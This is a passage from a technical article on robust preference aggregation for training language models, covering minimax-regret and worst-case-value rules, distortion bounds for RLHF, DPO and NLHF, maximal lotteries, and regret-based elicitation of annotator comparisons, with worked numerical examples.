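$$\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j.$$

The formula comes from checking one rival at a time, as in the Borda calculation. Suppose the rival policy always gives reply *i*. If the adversary raises the reward of that reply by δ, the rival gains δ, but the chosen policy also gains δ$\pi_i$ because it sometimes gives that reply too. The rival's lead therefore grows by δ(1 − $\pi_i$). Lowering the reward of another reply *j* by δ would add only δ$\pi_j$, which is never larger, so the adversary can use the whole budget on one reply. The most dangerous reply is one with a high fitted reward that the policy rarely gives.

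Solving for the policy one prompt at a time is exact only if its probabilities can be set separately for each prompt. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it can only approximate the separate solutions.

### The water-filling solution

Suppose the fitted rewards of three replies are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the adversary's budget is 0.5. If the policy always gives the first reply, the adversary raises the second reply's reward from 0.8 to 1.3, and the regret is 0.30. The minimax-regret policy gives the first reply with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. Its average fitted reward is 0.94, and $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$ is 0.65 for both replies, so its maximum regret is 0.5 + 0.65 − 0.94 = 0.21.

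Wang and colleagues call the general solution water-filling. It sets a threshold *t*, and every reply except the top one receives probability

$$\pi_i=\frac{\max(\hat r_i-t,\,0)}{\delta}.$$

The top reply receives the rest. To find the threshold *t*, the program first lowers it until the fitted rewards above it exceed it by a total of δ. Here that happens at 0.65, because 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5, and the second reply gets 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. To check whether hedging gives up too much reward, the program then adds up how far each reply above the threshold falls short of the top one. If the total exceeds δ, it raises the threshold until the total no longer does. Here the total is 0.2, so the threshold stays at 0.65.

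The worst-case-value rule uses the same set of rewards but maximizes the policy's guaranteed value. The adversary now does most damage by lowering the reward of the reply with the highest probability, so the rule maximizes

$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i.$$

With a budget of 0.5, the worst-case-value policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which guarantees a value of 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the 0.7–0.3 split. This policy does not depend on which of the top two replies has the higher fitted reward. Its maximum regret is 0.35, higher than that of always giving the first reply.

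| Budget | Minimax regret | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

Neither rule hedges until the budget exceeds 0.2, the gap between the top two replies. Above that, the regret rule shifts probability gradually, while the value rule shifts it in jumps. Both approach an even split over all replies as the budget grows.

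Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the replies correctly, the regret rule's true value is at least as high as the value rule's. If the fitted rewards in the example are accurate, the regret rule's policy is worth 0.94 and the value rule's 0.90. But when the ranking is correct, always giving the top reply earns 1.0, so the theorem shows that the regret rule loses no more reward to unnecessary caution than the value rule does. If the model has the top two replies in the wrong order, so that the one it ranks first has a true reward of 0.8 and the second 1.0, the regret rule gets 0.86 and the value rule 0.90.

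The comparison also depends on the shape of the feasible set. Suppose each reply's reward may be wrong by up to 0.25, instead of all the errors adding up to at most 0.5. Wang and colleagues show that the regret rule's policy stays the same. The value rule now subtracts 0.25 from every reply's reward, which leaves the replies in the same order, so it always gives the first reply. Its indifference between the top two replies therefore comes from the limit on total error and is not a general property of worst-case value.

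### Turning the rule into a reward bonus

Training can't directly set the probability of each of 10⁶⁰¹ replies. Wang and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and change only its scores. GRPO samples a group of replies to each prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Apart from the constant δ, minimizing worst-case regret means maximizing

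$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big).$$

A small increase in the probability of a reply raises the first term in proportion to the reply's fitted reward. If the reply also has the largest $\hat r_i$ − δ$\pi_i$, the increase lowers the second term in proportion to δ. The training algorithm can therefore add δ to that reply's fitted reward and leave the other rewards unchanged. In the example, if the policy always gives the first reply, the second reply gets a bonus of 0.5. Its reward is then 1.3, compared with 1.0 for the first, so training makes it more likely. The bonus stops favouring the second reply once its probability reaches 0.3, where $\hat r_i$ − δ$\pi_i$ is 0.65 for both replies.

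The reply that should get this bonus may not be in the sampled group. Wang and colleagues therefore also use a soft version, which spreads the bonus over many replies:

$$\text{bonus}_k=\delta\,\frac{e^{(\hat r_k-\delta\pi_k)/T}}{\sum_i e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/T}}.$$

The temperature *T* determines how evenly it is spread. The sum runs over all possible replies, but the program can estimate it from the group by giving less weight to replies that the policy is more likely to produce. Whole replies have extremely small probabilities, so the program divides each probability by the group's total and scales the budget to match. The method needs no extra calls to the language model.

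In the best-performing version, the budget also increases as the policy moves away from the initial model. This is because the reward model's errors tend to grow as the replies become less like those it was trained on, which causes over-optimisation. Ordinary RLHF uses the distance from the initial model as a penalty, but this version uses it only to set the budget.

The link between the exact theory and this algorithm is fairly loose. Wang and colleagues prove that the soft objective differs from the exact one by at most the temperature *T* times the logarithm of the number of possible replies. Their experiments use *T* = 2 and replies of up to 128 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this bound is about 2,800, while the measured improvements are around 1, so the case for the algorithm depends on how it performs.

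### What the experiment measured

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters, on prompts from a public dataset about helpful and harmless replies. The policy generated 16 replies to each prompt. They ran each method with five random seeds, training for 300 updates each time. The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters.

The gold reward was the score from a larger reward model that the policy never trained on. That model was trained on human comparisons, but Wang and colleagues do not report any human judgements of the outputs. The table lists each method's highest average gold reward on held-out prompts and the proxy reward at the same point, both as improvements over the initial model.

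| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Minimax regret, bonus to one sampled reply | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Five reward models, penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Five reward models, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict scores instead of comparing replies within a group.

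The regret method reached a higher gold reward and a lower proxy reward than GRPO, as a remedy for over-optimisation should. The worst-case value result suggests that this kind of pessimism can be worse than no safeguard. But the version of the regret method closest to the exact formula, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled reply, did worse than plain GRPO. The gain over GRPO therefore depends on the soft bonus and the growing budget as well as the choice of regret over value.

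The gold model was also less independent than the word "held-out" suggests. It labelled the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the proxy, after which the two models agreed on 85.7% of test pairs. Wang and colleagues also describe using it to calibrate the starting budget and tune the method's other settings, and they searched a grid of 20 combinations for the soft version with a growing budget. Picking each method's peak also requires gold scores, which a developer would not normally have. The five-model ensembles used different, small reward models, so their scores do not isolate the effect of averaging.

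All the methods performed similarly with a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs. Over-optimisation was more severe with the original proxy, which agreed on only 73.6%. The results are decent evidence that the regret bonus helps a small model when the proxy is useful but flawed, though they don't show that people would prefer the model's replies.

### Penalizing replies with few comparisons

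The budget in the regret method doesn't depend on how often annotators have compared a particular reply. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, use that information. They start from DPO, which skips the reward model, and give each reply its own uncertainty radius κ. Its true reward may lie anywhere within κ of the estimate. They then maximize worst-case value, so the adversary lowers every reward by its full radius. With τ again as the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy, the solution is

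$$\pi_{\text{robust}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)\,e^{-\kappa(y)/\tau}.$$

A developer can therefore apply the correction to a finished DPO policy by reweighting its probabilities, without training it again.

The radius is computed from a graph in which each point is a reply and the strength of each link is the number of comparisons between the two replies. A reply with weak links to the rest gets a large radius. Suppose annotators have compared X with Y 100 times and Y with Z 4 times. The radii are then 0.18 for X, 0.17 for Y and 0.33 for Z, times a common multiplier that depends on the desired confidence. If the multiplier is 1 and τ is 0.1, the odds of giving Z instead of X are about a fifth of what they would be under ordinary DPO.

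The guarantee requires a chain of comparisons linking all the replies to a prompt, which most preference datasets lack. If annotators compared only two replies to a prompt, those two have equal radii, so the correction doesn't change the odds between them. A reply that nobody has compared has no finite radius.

In a simulated grid world with safe and risky actions and very uneven numbers of comparisons, the robust policy earned about 7% more reward than DPO and violated 73% fewer constraints. In the language-model test, Ahmed and colleagues reduced the probability of replies to prompts where the DPO model barely distinguished the preferred reply from the rejected one. They did not use comparison counts in this test. Accuracy at predicting people's preferences stayed at 58% (confidence interval 48% to 67%). The gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected replies widened slightly,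 but this isn't evidence of better replies.

Hahami and colleagues derive a similar penalty for an explicit reward model. If its uncertainty about a reply is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the pessimistic reward is

$$\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}.$$

The strength of the reference penalty determines how much uncertainty lowers the reward, so the developer doesn't need to tune a separate setting. With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.4 and τ = 0.2, the pessimistic reward is 0.6.

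Minimax regret can favour a reply that these penalties would reject. Suppose X has an estimated reward of 1.0, give or take 0.1, and Z has few comparisons and an estimate of 1.1, give or take 0.5. Maximising worst-case value selects X, which is worth at least 0.9, while Z may be worth only 0.6. Minimax regret selects Z, because choosing Z risks a regret of at most 0.5, while choosing X risks 0.7 if Z is worth 1.6 and X only 0.9. The better choice depends on why Z scores so well. In over-optimisation, high scores on unfamiliar replies are often mistakes, which favours the penalty. If annotators simply haven't seen many replies of that kind, the penalty could keep the policy away from the best ones.

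## Combining many annotators who each answer little

Each annotator gives only a few answers, so developers pool them and work with totals, such as the share of people who prefer one reply to another. Even exact totals may not determine which reply is best on average, because they show how many people prefer a reply but only partly how much they care. Pooled comparisons may therefore fail to settle trade-offs between people, much as comparisons within one prompt cannot settle trade-offs between prompts.

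### An even vote with unequal stakes

Suppose each annotator has a utility between 0 and 1 for each of two replies, X and Y. A minority of 10% values X at 1 and Y at 0. The other 90% value Y at 0.048 and X at 0, so they hardly care. Each person answers according to a Bradley–Terry model of her own utilities *u*:

$$P(x\succ y)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

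The parameter β sets how decisive people are. At β = 4.6, a person picks a reply worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. The minority then picks X 99% of the time, and the majority picks X about 44.6% of the time. X receives 50% of the votes (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.446), even though its average utility is 0.10 and Y's is 0.043.

If the minority loved Y instead and the majority slightly preferred X, the votes would still split evenly, but Y would be the better reply. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can happen whenever the curve linking utility gaps to choices is not straight. The minority's gap is 21 times as large as the majority's, but it moves each voter's choice probability only 9 times as far from 50%. Collecting more single answers would measure the 50% split more precisely without showing which population produced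 it.

### A ratio instead of a difference

Distortion measures how much average utility a method can lose in this way. Write *U*(π) for the average utility of policy π across the population, and $\pi_f$ for the policy that method *f* learns from unlimited comparisons. Then

$$\text{distortion}(f)=\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\max_{\pi}U(\pi)}{U(\pi_f)}.$$

A distortion of 2 means that the method always delivers at least half of the best achievable average. Halpern and colleagues also define distortion for a given set of vote shares, as the worst ratio over all populations that could have produced those shares. That version resembles max regret over a feasible set, except that it uses the ratio of the best achievable average to the method's average rather than the difference between them.

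Which population is worse can depend on which of the two measures we use. In both rows below, the votes split evenly at β = 4.6 and a developer chooses Y.

| Minority who value only X | Value of Y to everyone else | Average for X | Average for Y | Ratio | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.048 | 0.10 | 0.043 | 2.3 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

The first population has the higher ratio, although its members lose less than a third as much utility from the mistake. Distortion also depends on the choice of zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the first row would lower the ratio to 1.1 and leave the regret unchanged.

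### The best guarantee from one answer each

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how low distortion can go for one prompt with a finite set of options. They draw annotators at random from a population with any mixture of tastes and with utilities between 0 and 1. Each annotator compares randomly drawn pairs of options and answers by the formula above. The main bounds assume unlimited annotators, so they reflect missing information rather than sampling error.

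If each annotator gives one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The proof extends the example of X and Y. A small minority values only X, while everyone else gets no utility from X and the same tiny utility from every other option. With the right group sizes, each annotator's single answer is equally likely to favor either option in any pair. The data would be the same if another option took X's role. A method can therefore only guess which option the minority values, and with a thousand options it may be right 0.1% of the time.

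As the majority's utility shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches *D*(β), but the regret also approaches zero, so the loss is proportionally large but very small in absolute terms. This makes the bound less alarming for a developer who cares about absolute losses, though the second row of the table shows that an even split can also hide a substantial absolute loss.

A second answer from the same person can break the tie. In the 10% population, someone who chose X over one rival is more likely to belong to the minority. If her answers are independent given her utilities, she chooses X over a second rival about 55% of the time, rather than 50%. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes under some structural conditions. A developer should therefore record which answers came from the same person, even if each person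 gives only two.

Standard methods don't use this link. A Condorcet loser is an option that loses a majority vote to every other option. Gölz and colleagues show that, even when each person gives several answers, *D*(β) remains a lower bound for any method that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most one divided by the number of options. RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a policy to win votes against rival policies, both satisfy this condition when nothing keeps the policy near its starting point.

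The table applies their formulas to three levels of decisiveness.

| β | Chance of picking a reply worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lower bound for any method, reached by NLHF | RLHF with no penalty for leaving the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | between 3.15 and 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | between 8.0 and 25 |

Distortion is much worse in older results, which assume that people always choose the option they prefer, however slightly. Under that assumption, the Borda rule has infinite distortion, and even the best randomised rule has distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. Bradley–Terry noise helps because people who barely care answer almost at random, so their votes mostly cancel out. The improvement depends on randomness being a sign of indifference, which it may not be if answers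 are unstable for other reasons.

### Reward learning as a Borda vote

RLHF does worse than the lower bound because fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to a mixed population amounts to a Borda vote. An option's Borda score is the average share of the population's votes it wins against a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda score. Ernst Zermelo published the identity behind the proof in 1929.

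At the best fit, small changes to the reward *r*(*y*) cannot improve the likelihood. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big],$$

where *z* is a random rival. The right side increases with *r*(*y*), so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward. If training has no penalty for leaving the starting policy, it puts all probability on the option with the highest reward, which is the Borda winner. With the penalty, training multiplies the probability of higher-scoring options by larger factors, but an option that was very unlikely at the start may remain so.

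The theorem assumes that the vote shares are known for every pair, that each option's reward can be adjusted independently, and that the two options in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. Real reward models share parameters between replies and are trained on few of the pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues in which a reward model that is linear in fixed features ranks one reply below another even though every annotator prefers the first. The equivalence with Borda therefore describes pooling under ideal conditions.

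A Borda vote can pick a reply with lower average utility than one that wins all its majority votes. Suppose β is 6, half the annotators value reply J at 1 and the other half value it at 0, and everyone values K at 1/3 and L at 0. J has the highest average utility, at 1/2, and wins both of its majority votes, with 55% against K and 75% against L. But K gets 88% against L, so its average vote share is 67%, compared with 65% for J. Reward learning therefore picks K, which has two thirds of J's average utility.

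K wins because everyone finds it acceptable, but the people who love J are worse off. The outcome also depends on L, which nobody wants. Without L in the comparisons, J would win, and adding near-copies of L would increase K's lead. A developer can therefore change the winner by sampling more bad replies.

### When staying close to the starting policy makes things worse

A limit on how far the policy may move can greatly increase the distortion of RLHF. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which almost all the compared replies are excellent, but the starting policy hardly ever writes them and the limit prevents it from learning to, so it must choose between two weaker replies, S and T.

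In an example with β = 10, nearly everyone values the excellent replies at 1, reply S at 0.1 and reply T at 0. One annotator in 2,200 values T at 1 and everything else at 0. The average utility of S is about 220 times that of T, and S would win 73% of direct comparisons, but annotators rarely see S and T together. Against the excellent replies, T wins 0.050% of the time and S wins 0.035%, because the minority's votes for T outnumber the random votes for S. If S and T are rare enough in the data, the fitted reward ranks T above S, and RLHF gives T almost all the probability.

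In this construction, distortion grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can be unbounded if the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently. DPO has the same bounds because a change of variables turns its training objective into the objective used to fit the reward model.

With less decisive annotators (β = 4.6), the same construction gives a ratio of only about 2.2. The construction also requires the compared replies to differ sharply from those the starting policy produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. The result is therefore a greater concern for developers who reuse comparisons of other models' replies than for those who compare fresh samples from their own model.

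### Playing against another policy

Maximal lotteries, also called minimax winners, avoid fitting a reward. For two options, define the margin *M*(*x*, *y*) as the share of annotators who prefer *x* minus the share who prefer *y*. A maximal lottery is a randomised choice *p* that solves

$$\max_p\;\min_q\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p,\;y\sim q}\big[M(x,y)\big],$$

where *q* is any other randomised choice. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero and the lottery never loses on average. If one option beats every other by majority, it receives all the probability, as J does above. If three options form a cycle with equal margins, each receives a third.

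NLHF applies this idea to whole policies. It trains a policy against opponents built from its earlier versions, aiming for one that gets at least half the votes against any rival. The policy and its opponent must stay equally close to the reference policy.

Its distortion bound has a short proof. For utilities between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry curve satisfies

$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u(x)-\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,u(y).$$

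Let *x* come from the NLHF policy and *y* from the policy with the highest average utility among those allowed. Averaged over annotators, the left side is at least zero, because no allowed policy wins a majority against the NLHF policy. Rearranging the right side then shows that the best policy's average utility is at most *D*(β) times that of the NLHF policy. Gölz and colleagues therefore match the lower bound exactly. The result holds for any starting policy and regardless of which pairs annotators see most often, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

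The minimum over *q* represents an opponent of the maximal lottery who chooses other replies but cannot change the vote shares. The adversary in minimax regret also fills in the missing answers.

*Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair that nobody has compared as a tie. In the running example of four replies and three annotators, if we include Annotator 2's implied preference for B over C, always giving B is then a maximal lottery. So is giving B and D with equal probability, although D lost both of its comparisons and has the largest max regret of the four replies. This mix qualifies because nobody compared D with B, and B's wins over A and C offset D's losses to them. No reply beats a maximal lottery on the recorded shares, but one could beat it once the missing comparisons are collected.

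### When the pooled vote hides a group

A policy that wins the pooled vote can serve some groups badly. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three language models and two groups of users. Both groups prefer Model 1 to Model 2 and Model 2 to Model 3, but English speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 3, while Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to Model 1. Each preference has 80% support within its group. If 51% of users speak English, Model 1 beats both other models in the pooled vote and the maximal lottery always selects it, but among Spanish speakers it gets 20% of the votes against Model 3. If the English share falls to 49%, the lottery gives Models 1 and 3 almost half the probability each.

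The robust lottery adds an adversary who chooses the mix of groups. If the adversary can choose any mix, the lottery selects Model 1 two thirds of the time and Model 2 one third. No model gets more than 60% of the votes against this lottery in either group. English speakers do worse under it than they would if Model 1 were always selected.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery selected a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, the majorities in two language groups drawn at random in proportion to their size preferred different models 42–47% of the time. On votes not used to compute them, the robust lotteries improved the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. This is good evidence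 that pooling votes hides real differences between groups, although prompt language is only a rough guide to what people want.

### Minimising the worst regret of any group

Robust lotteries require known groups. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, infer them from the answers. Their algorithm first estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each of *K* types. It then trains a DPO policy for every type, weighting each person's answers by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Finally, it mixes the policies to minimise the largest regret of any type:

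$$\min_\pi\;\max_{k}\;\big[R_k(\pi_k)-R_k(\pi)\big],$$

where $R_k$ is the average reward to type *k* and $\pi_k$ is the policy trained for that type. The adversary here picks a group of people, and the method treats each group's estimated rewards as correct.

Chidambaram and colleagues use regret because the choice of reply may matter little to a group with low rewards. Suppose three replies are worth (0, 0.01, 0.02) to one user and (0, 10, 1) to another. Maximising the lowest reward selects the third reply, which gives the first user 0.01 more than the second reply would and the second user 9 less. Minimising the largest regret selects the second reply.

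The test used 200 simulated annotators who answered ten questions each. Three types made up 53.5%, 33.5% and 13% of the sample, and each type preferred a different one of three replies. Ordinary DPO served only the largest type. The regret method gave each reply about a third of the probability, so all three types had equal regret, but the share of people who got their preferred reply fell from 53.5% to about 33%. The test involved no language model. The types would be much harder to infer if each annotator answered only one question.

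The criterion does not depend on group size, which protects small groups but can greatly lower utility for everyone else. In the example of X and Y, group-wise minimax regret gives X about 95% of the time, whether the minority is 10% of the population or 0.1%. At 10%, this is close to the best policy for average utility. At 0.1%, its average utility is about a fifteenth of what always giving Y would achieve.

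The algorithm measures how much a type cares by how consistently its members answer, so a group that answers more erratically will seem to have less at stake and receive less protection.

### Using only the direction of each majority

The sign estimator aims at average utility and doesn't need to sort annotators into types. It fits a single reward function to the pooled comparisons, minimizing the number it orders wrongly instead of maximizing the usual log-likelihood. With enough data, the fit depends on which reply most people prefer in each pair. The size of the majorities matters only when the function cannot match them all, in which case larger majorities get more weight.

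This recovers the correct order if the majority in each pair favours the reply with the higher average utility. One sufficient condition is that people's utility gaps between the two replies are spread symmetrically around their average. Each annotator whose gap is far above the average then has a counterpart equally far below it, so these differences cannot turn the majority against the better reply. The example of J, K and L satisfies this condition. J is worth 2/3 more than K to half the annotators and 1/3 less to the other half, and the gaps involving L are also symmetric. The sign estimator ranks the replies J, K, L, in order of average utility, while ordinary reward learning ranks K first.

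The symmetry fails when a minority has intense preferences. If 9% of annotators value only X and the other 91% slightly prefer Y, then Y gets 50.5% of the votes. The sign estimator and a maximal lottery both select Y, although X's average utility is about twice Y's. Group-wise minimax regret would still select X about 95% of the time.

Some developers already replace each pair's votes with the majority answer before they fit a reward model, which discards the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins. No single reward function can represent a cycle of majorities, so the sign estimator has to overrule at least one majority in the cycle, whereas a maximal lottery can randomise among the replies.

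## Choosing the next comparison to ask for

A developer who can ask the annotators more questions may be able to reduce the max regret left by their existing answers. Under Lu and Boutilier's stopping rule, the developer chooses now if minimax regret is low enough to tolerate and otherwise asks another question. A tolerance of zero means asking until some option is certain to be the best or tied for best.

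Before annotators answer any questions, any option could be last in every ranking while another is first in every ranking. With *n* annotators and *m* options, minimax regret under Borda scoring therefore starts at *n*(*m* − 1), which is 9 points in the running example. The five recorded answers lowered it to 5. Correct answers can only remove completions from the feasible set, so minimax regret never rises, and the developer can stop after any question with a valid bound on regret. How much regret to tolerate depends on how much harm a poor choice would do and how much of the annotators' time a better one is worth.

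### Questions that can shrink the witness's lead

An answer can lower the max regret of the present choice only if it reduces its witness's lead, so many questions cannot lower the bound immediately. Lu and Boutilier's *current solution strategy* considers only questions that could reduce that lead. It checks what each annotator has said about the present choice *a* and its witness *w*.

- If her answers leave *a* and *w* unordered, the program asks her to compare them. A preference for *a* turns a positive lead for *w* into a negative one.
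- If they place *w* above *a*, the worst completion puts as many options as possible between the two. The program asks whether she prefers *a* to one of those options, or one of them to *w*. A yes removes that option from the gap, along with any others that must move with it.
- If they place *a* above *w*, the worst completion keeps free options out of the gap. The program looks for an option that must be below *a* but may be on either side of *w*, or one that must be above *w* but may be on either side of *a*. A favourable answer puts the option between them and pushes *w* further down. If there is no such option, the program asks about one with no fixed order relative to either, to prepare for a later question.

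Annotator 2, who ranks B above A above C and has not placed D, illustrates the last two cases. If A is the choice, B is the witness, and she prefers A to D, then D cannot lie between B and A, and B's lead falls from 2 to 1. If B is the choice and A the witness, the program might first ask whether she prefers D to A. If she does, A's lead does not change yet. But if she then prefers B to D, D must lie between B and A, and A's lead falls from −1 to −2.

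The program scores each question by how much the lead would fall if the annotator gave the favourable answer, and asks the question with the highest score. The score is optimistic because it doesn't account for how likely that answer is.

Even so, the strategy always reaches zero regret under Borda scoring if all the answers are correct. When no useful question about *a* and *w* is left, the answers fix the distance between them in every ranking, so *w* has the same lead over *a* in every completion. If that lead were positive, *w* would have a smaller max regret than *a*, and the program would have chosen *w*.

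### Asking Annotator 3 about A and B

In the running example, the current choice is B, with a max regret of 5, and its witnesses are A and D. Suppose the program works with A. Annotator 2 already prefers B to A, and the other two have not compared them. If either one preferred B, A's lead would change from 3 to −1, so the two questions tie. Suppose the program asks Annotator 3.

The table adds his largest leads, recalculated for each answer, to the unchanged leads from the other two annotators.

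| Choice | Rival | Annotators 1 and 2 | Annotator 3 if he prefers B | Total | Annotator 3 if he prefers A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3 | 3 | 6 | −1 | 2 |
| A | C | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A | D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | A | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | D | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| C | A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| C | B | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| C | D | 5 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
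| D | A | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| D | B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| D | C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

If he prefers B, the max regrets are 6 for A, 4 for B, 8 for C and 9 for D. B is still the choice, and minimax regret falls from 5 to 4. A's lead over B drops by 4 points, but D's lead drops by only 1, so D becomes the only witness.

If Annotator 3 prefers A, the max regrets are 2 for A, 5 for B, 7 for C and 8 for D. The choice switches from B to A, and minimax regret falls from 5 to 2, because A's earlier worst case required Annotator 3 to rank B first and A last, which this answer rules out.

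Asking Annotator 1 instead would lower minimax regret to 1 if she preferred B and to 4 if she preferred A. Both questions therefore guarantee minimax regret of at most 4. If all completions are equally likely, Annotator 1 prefers B with probability 1/4, because she has already ranked A above two other replies. Annotator 3 prefers B with probability 1/2. Expected minimax regret is therefore 3.25 after asking Annotator 1 and 3 after asking Annotator 3, a small advantage that the strategy doesn't calculate.

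If Annotator 3 prefers A, two more answers could reduce minimax regret to zero. Suppose Annotator 1 also prefers A to B, and Annotator 2 prefers A to D. Then no alternative can outscore A, although C could still tie with it. Eight of the eighteen pairwise preferences would still be unknown.

### How many questions real rankings require

Lu and Boutilier tested the strategy on two collections of real rankings. One has 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The other has 3,662 complete ballots, each ranking 12 candidates, from the Dublin North constituency in Ireland's 2002 election. A program answered each question from the recorded ranking.

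They compared the strategy with two others. One asked random questions whose answers were not yet known. The other chose the question whose less informative answer would reveal the most new pairwise preferences, whether or not they affected the winner. The table gives the average number of comparisons per voter needed to reach zero regret, with the share of all possible pairs in brackets. The last row gives the number needed to sort a voter's whole list with merge sort, a standard sorting method.

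| Method | Sushi, 45 pairs | Dublin North, 66 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Current solution strategy | 11.8 (26%) | 18.6 (28%) |
| Most new preferences | 20.6 (46%) | 31.8 (48%) |
| Random | 20.6 (46%) | 31.2 (47%) |
| Sorting the full list | 25 (56%) | 33 (50%) |

In these tests, choosing comparisons to reveal the most new preferences did no better than choosing them at random. Asking about the options that could still change the choice reduced the number of comparisons needed.

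Accepting some regret reduces the number of comparisons much further. On the Dublin ballots, the current solution strategy lowered minimax regret to 18% of its starting value after 5.8 comparisons per voter, about 9% of the pairs. The other two methods needed 24 to 26 comparisons per voter to reach the same level. At 18%, the winner could still outscore the chosen candidate by about two places per voter, so the bound may be too loose for an important choice.

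The program can also ask a voter for her next-best option. Naming a favourite among ten options answers nine pairwise comparisons at once. On the sushi data, the current solution strategy needed 3.4 such answers per voter, compared with 4.2 when the program asked every voter in turn and 5.5 when it picked voters at random. On the Dublin ballots, the numbers were 5.5, 6.9 and 8.4.

The savings depend on how similar people's rankings are. Lu and Boutilier also generated groups of 100 voters ranking 20 options from a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it orders differently from a central ranking. The strategy needed more questions as the voters' rankings became more varied, and when the rankings were almost uniformly random, it needed nearly all of the information in them.

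These results are good evidence that a winner can often be found from about a quarter of the pairs. But every simulated answer was correct and consistent with a full ranking, so the bound would be less dependable with human annotators. Each question also depends on the previous answers, so consulting all 5,000 sushi voters would take about 59,000 questions, asked one at a time. Lu and Boutilier note that asking in batches reduces the waiting, and that an earlier method by Kalech and colleagues does this but can require more questions in total.

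### When partial rankings are not enough

Lu and Boutilier cite a result by Conitzer and Sandholm that finding the exact Borda winner requires, in the worst case, an amount of information that grows as *nm* log *m*. Writing down every annotator's full ranking takes an amount that grows at the same rate, because there are *m*! possible rankings and log *m*! grows like *m* log *m*. So no method of choosing questions can greatly reduce the information needed for every set of rankings.

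The experiments don't contradict the theorem, because it covers worst-case rankings, whereas people's tastes in sushi or politicians overlap. The Mallows results suggest that a developer whose annotators' preferences have little in common should plan to collect nearly full rankings.

She can also avoid the theorem by accepting a weaker guarantee. Lu and Boutilier report that Lee and colleagues find an approximate Borda winner with high probability, using a number of comparisons that grows only logarithmically with the number of options and does not depend on the number of voters. This guarantee allows a small chance of failure, whereas max regret covers every completion.

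### Knowing the number of questions beforehand

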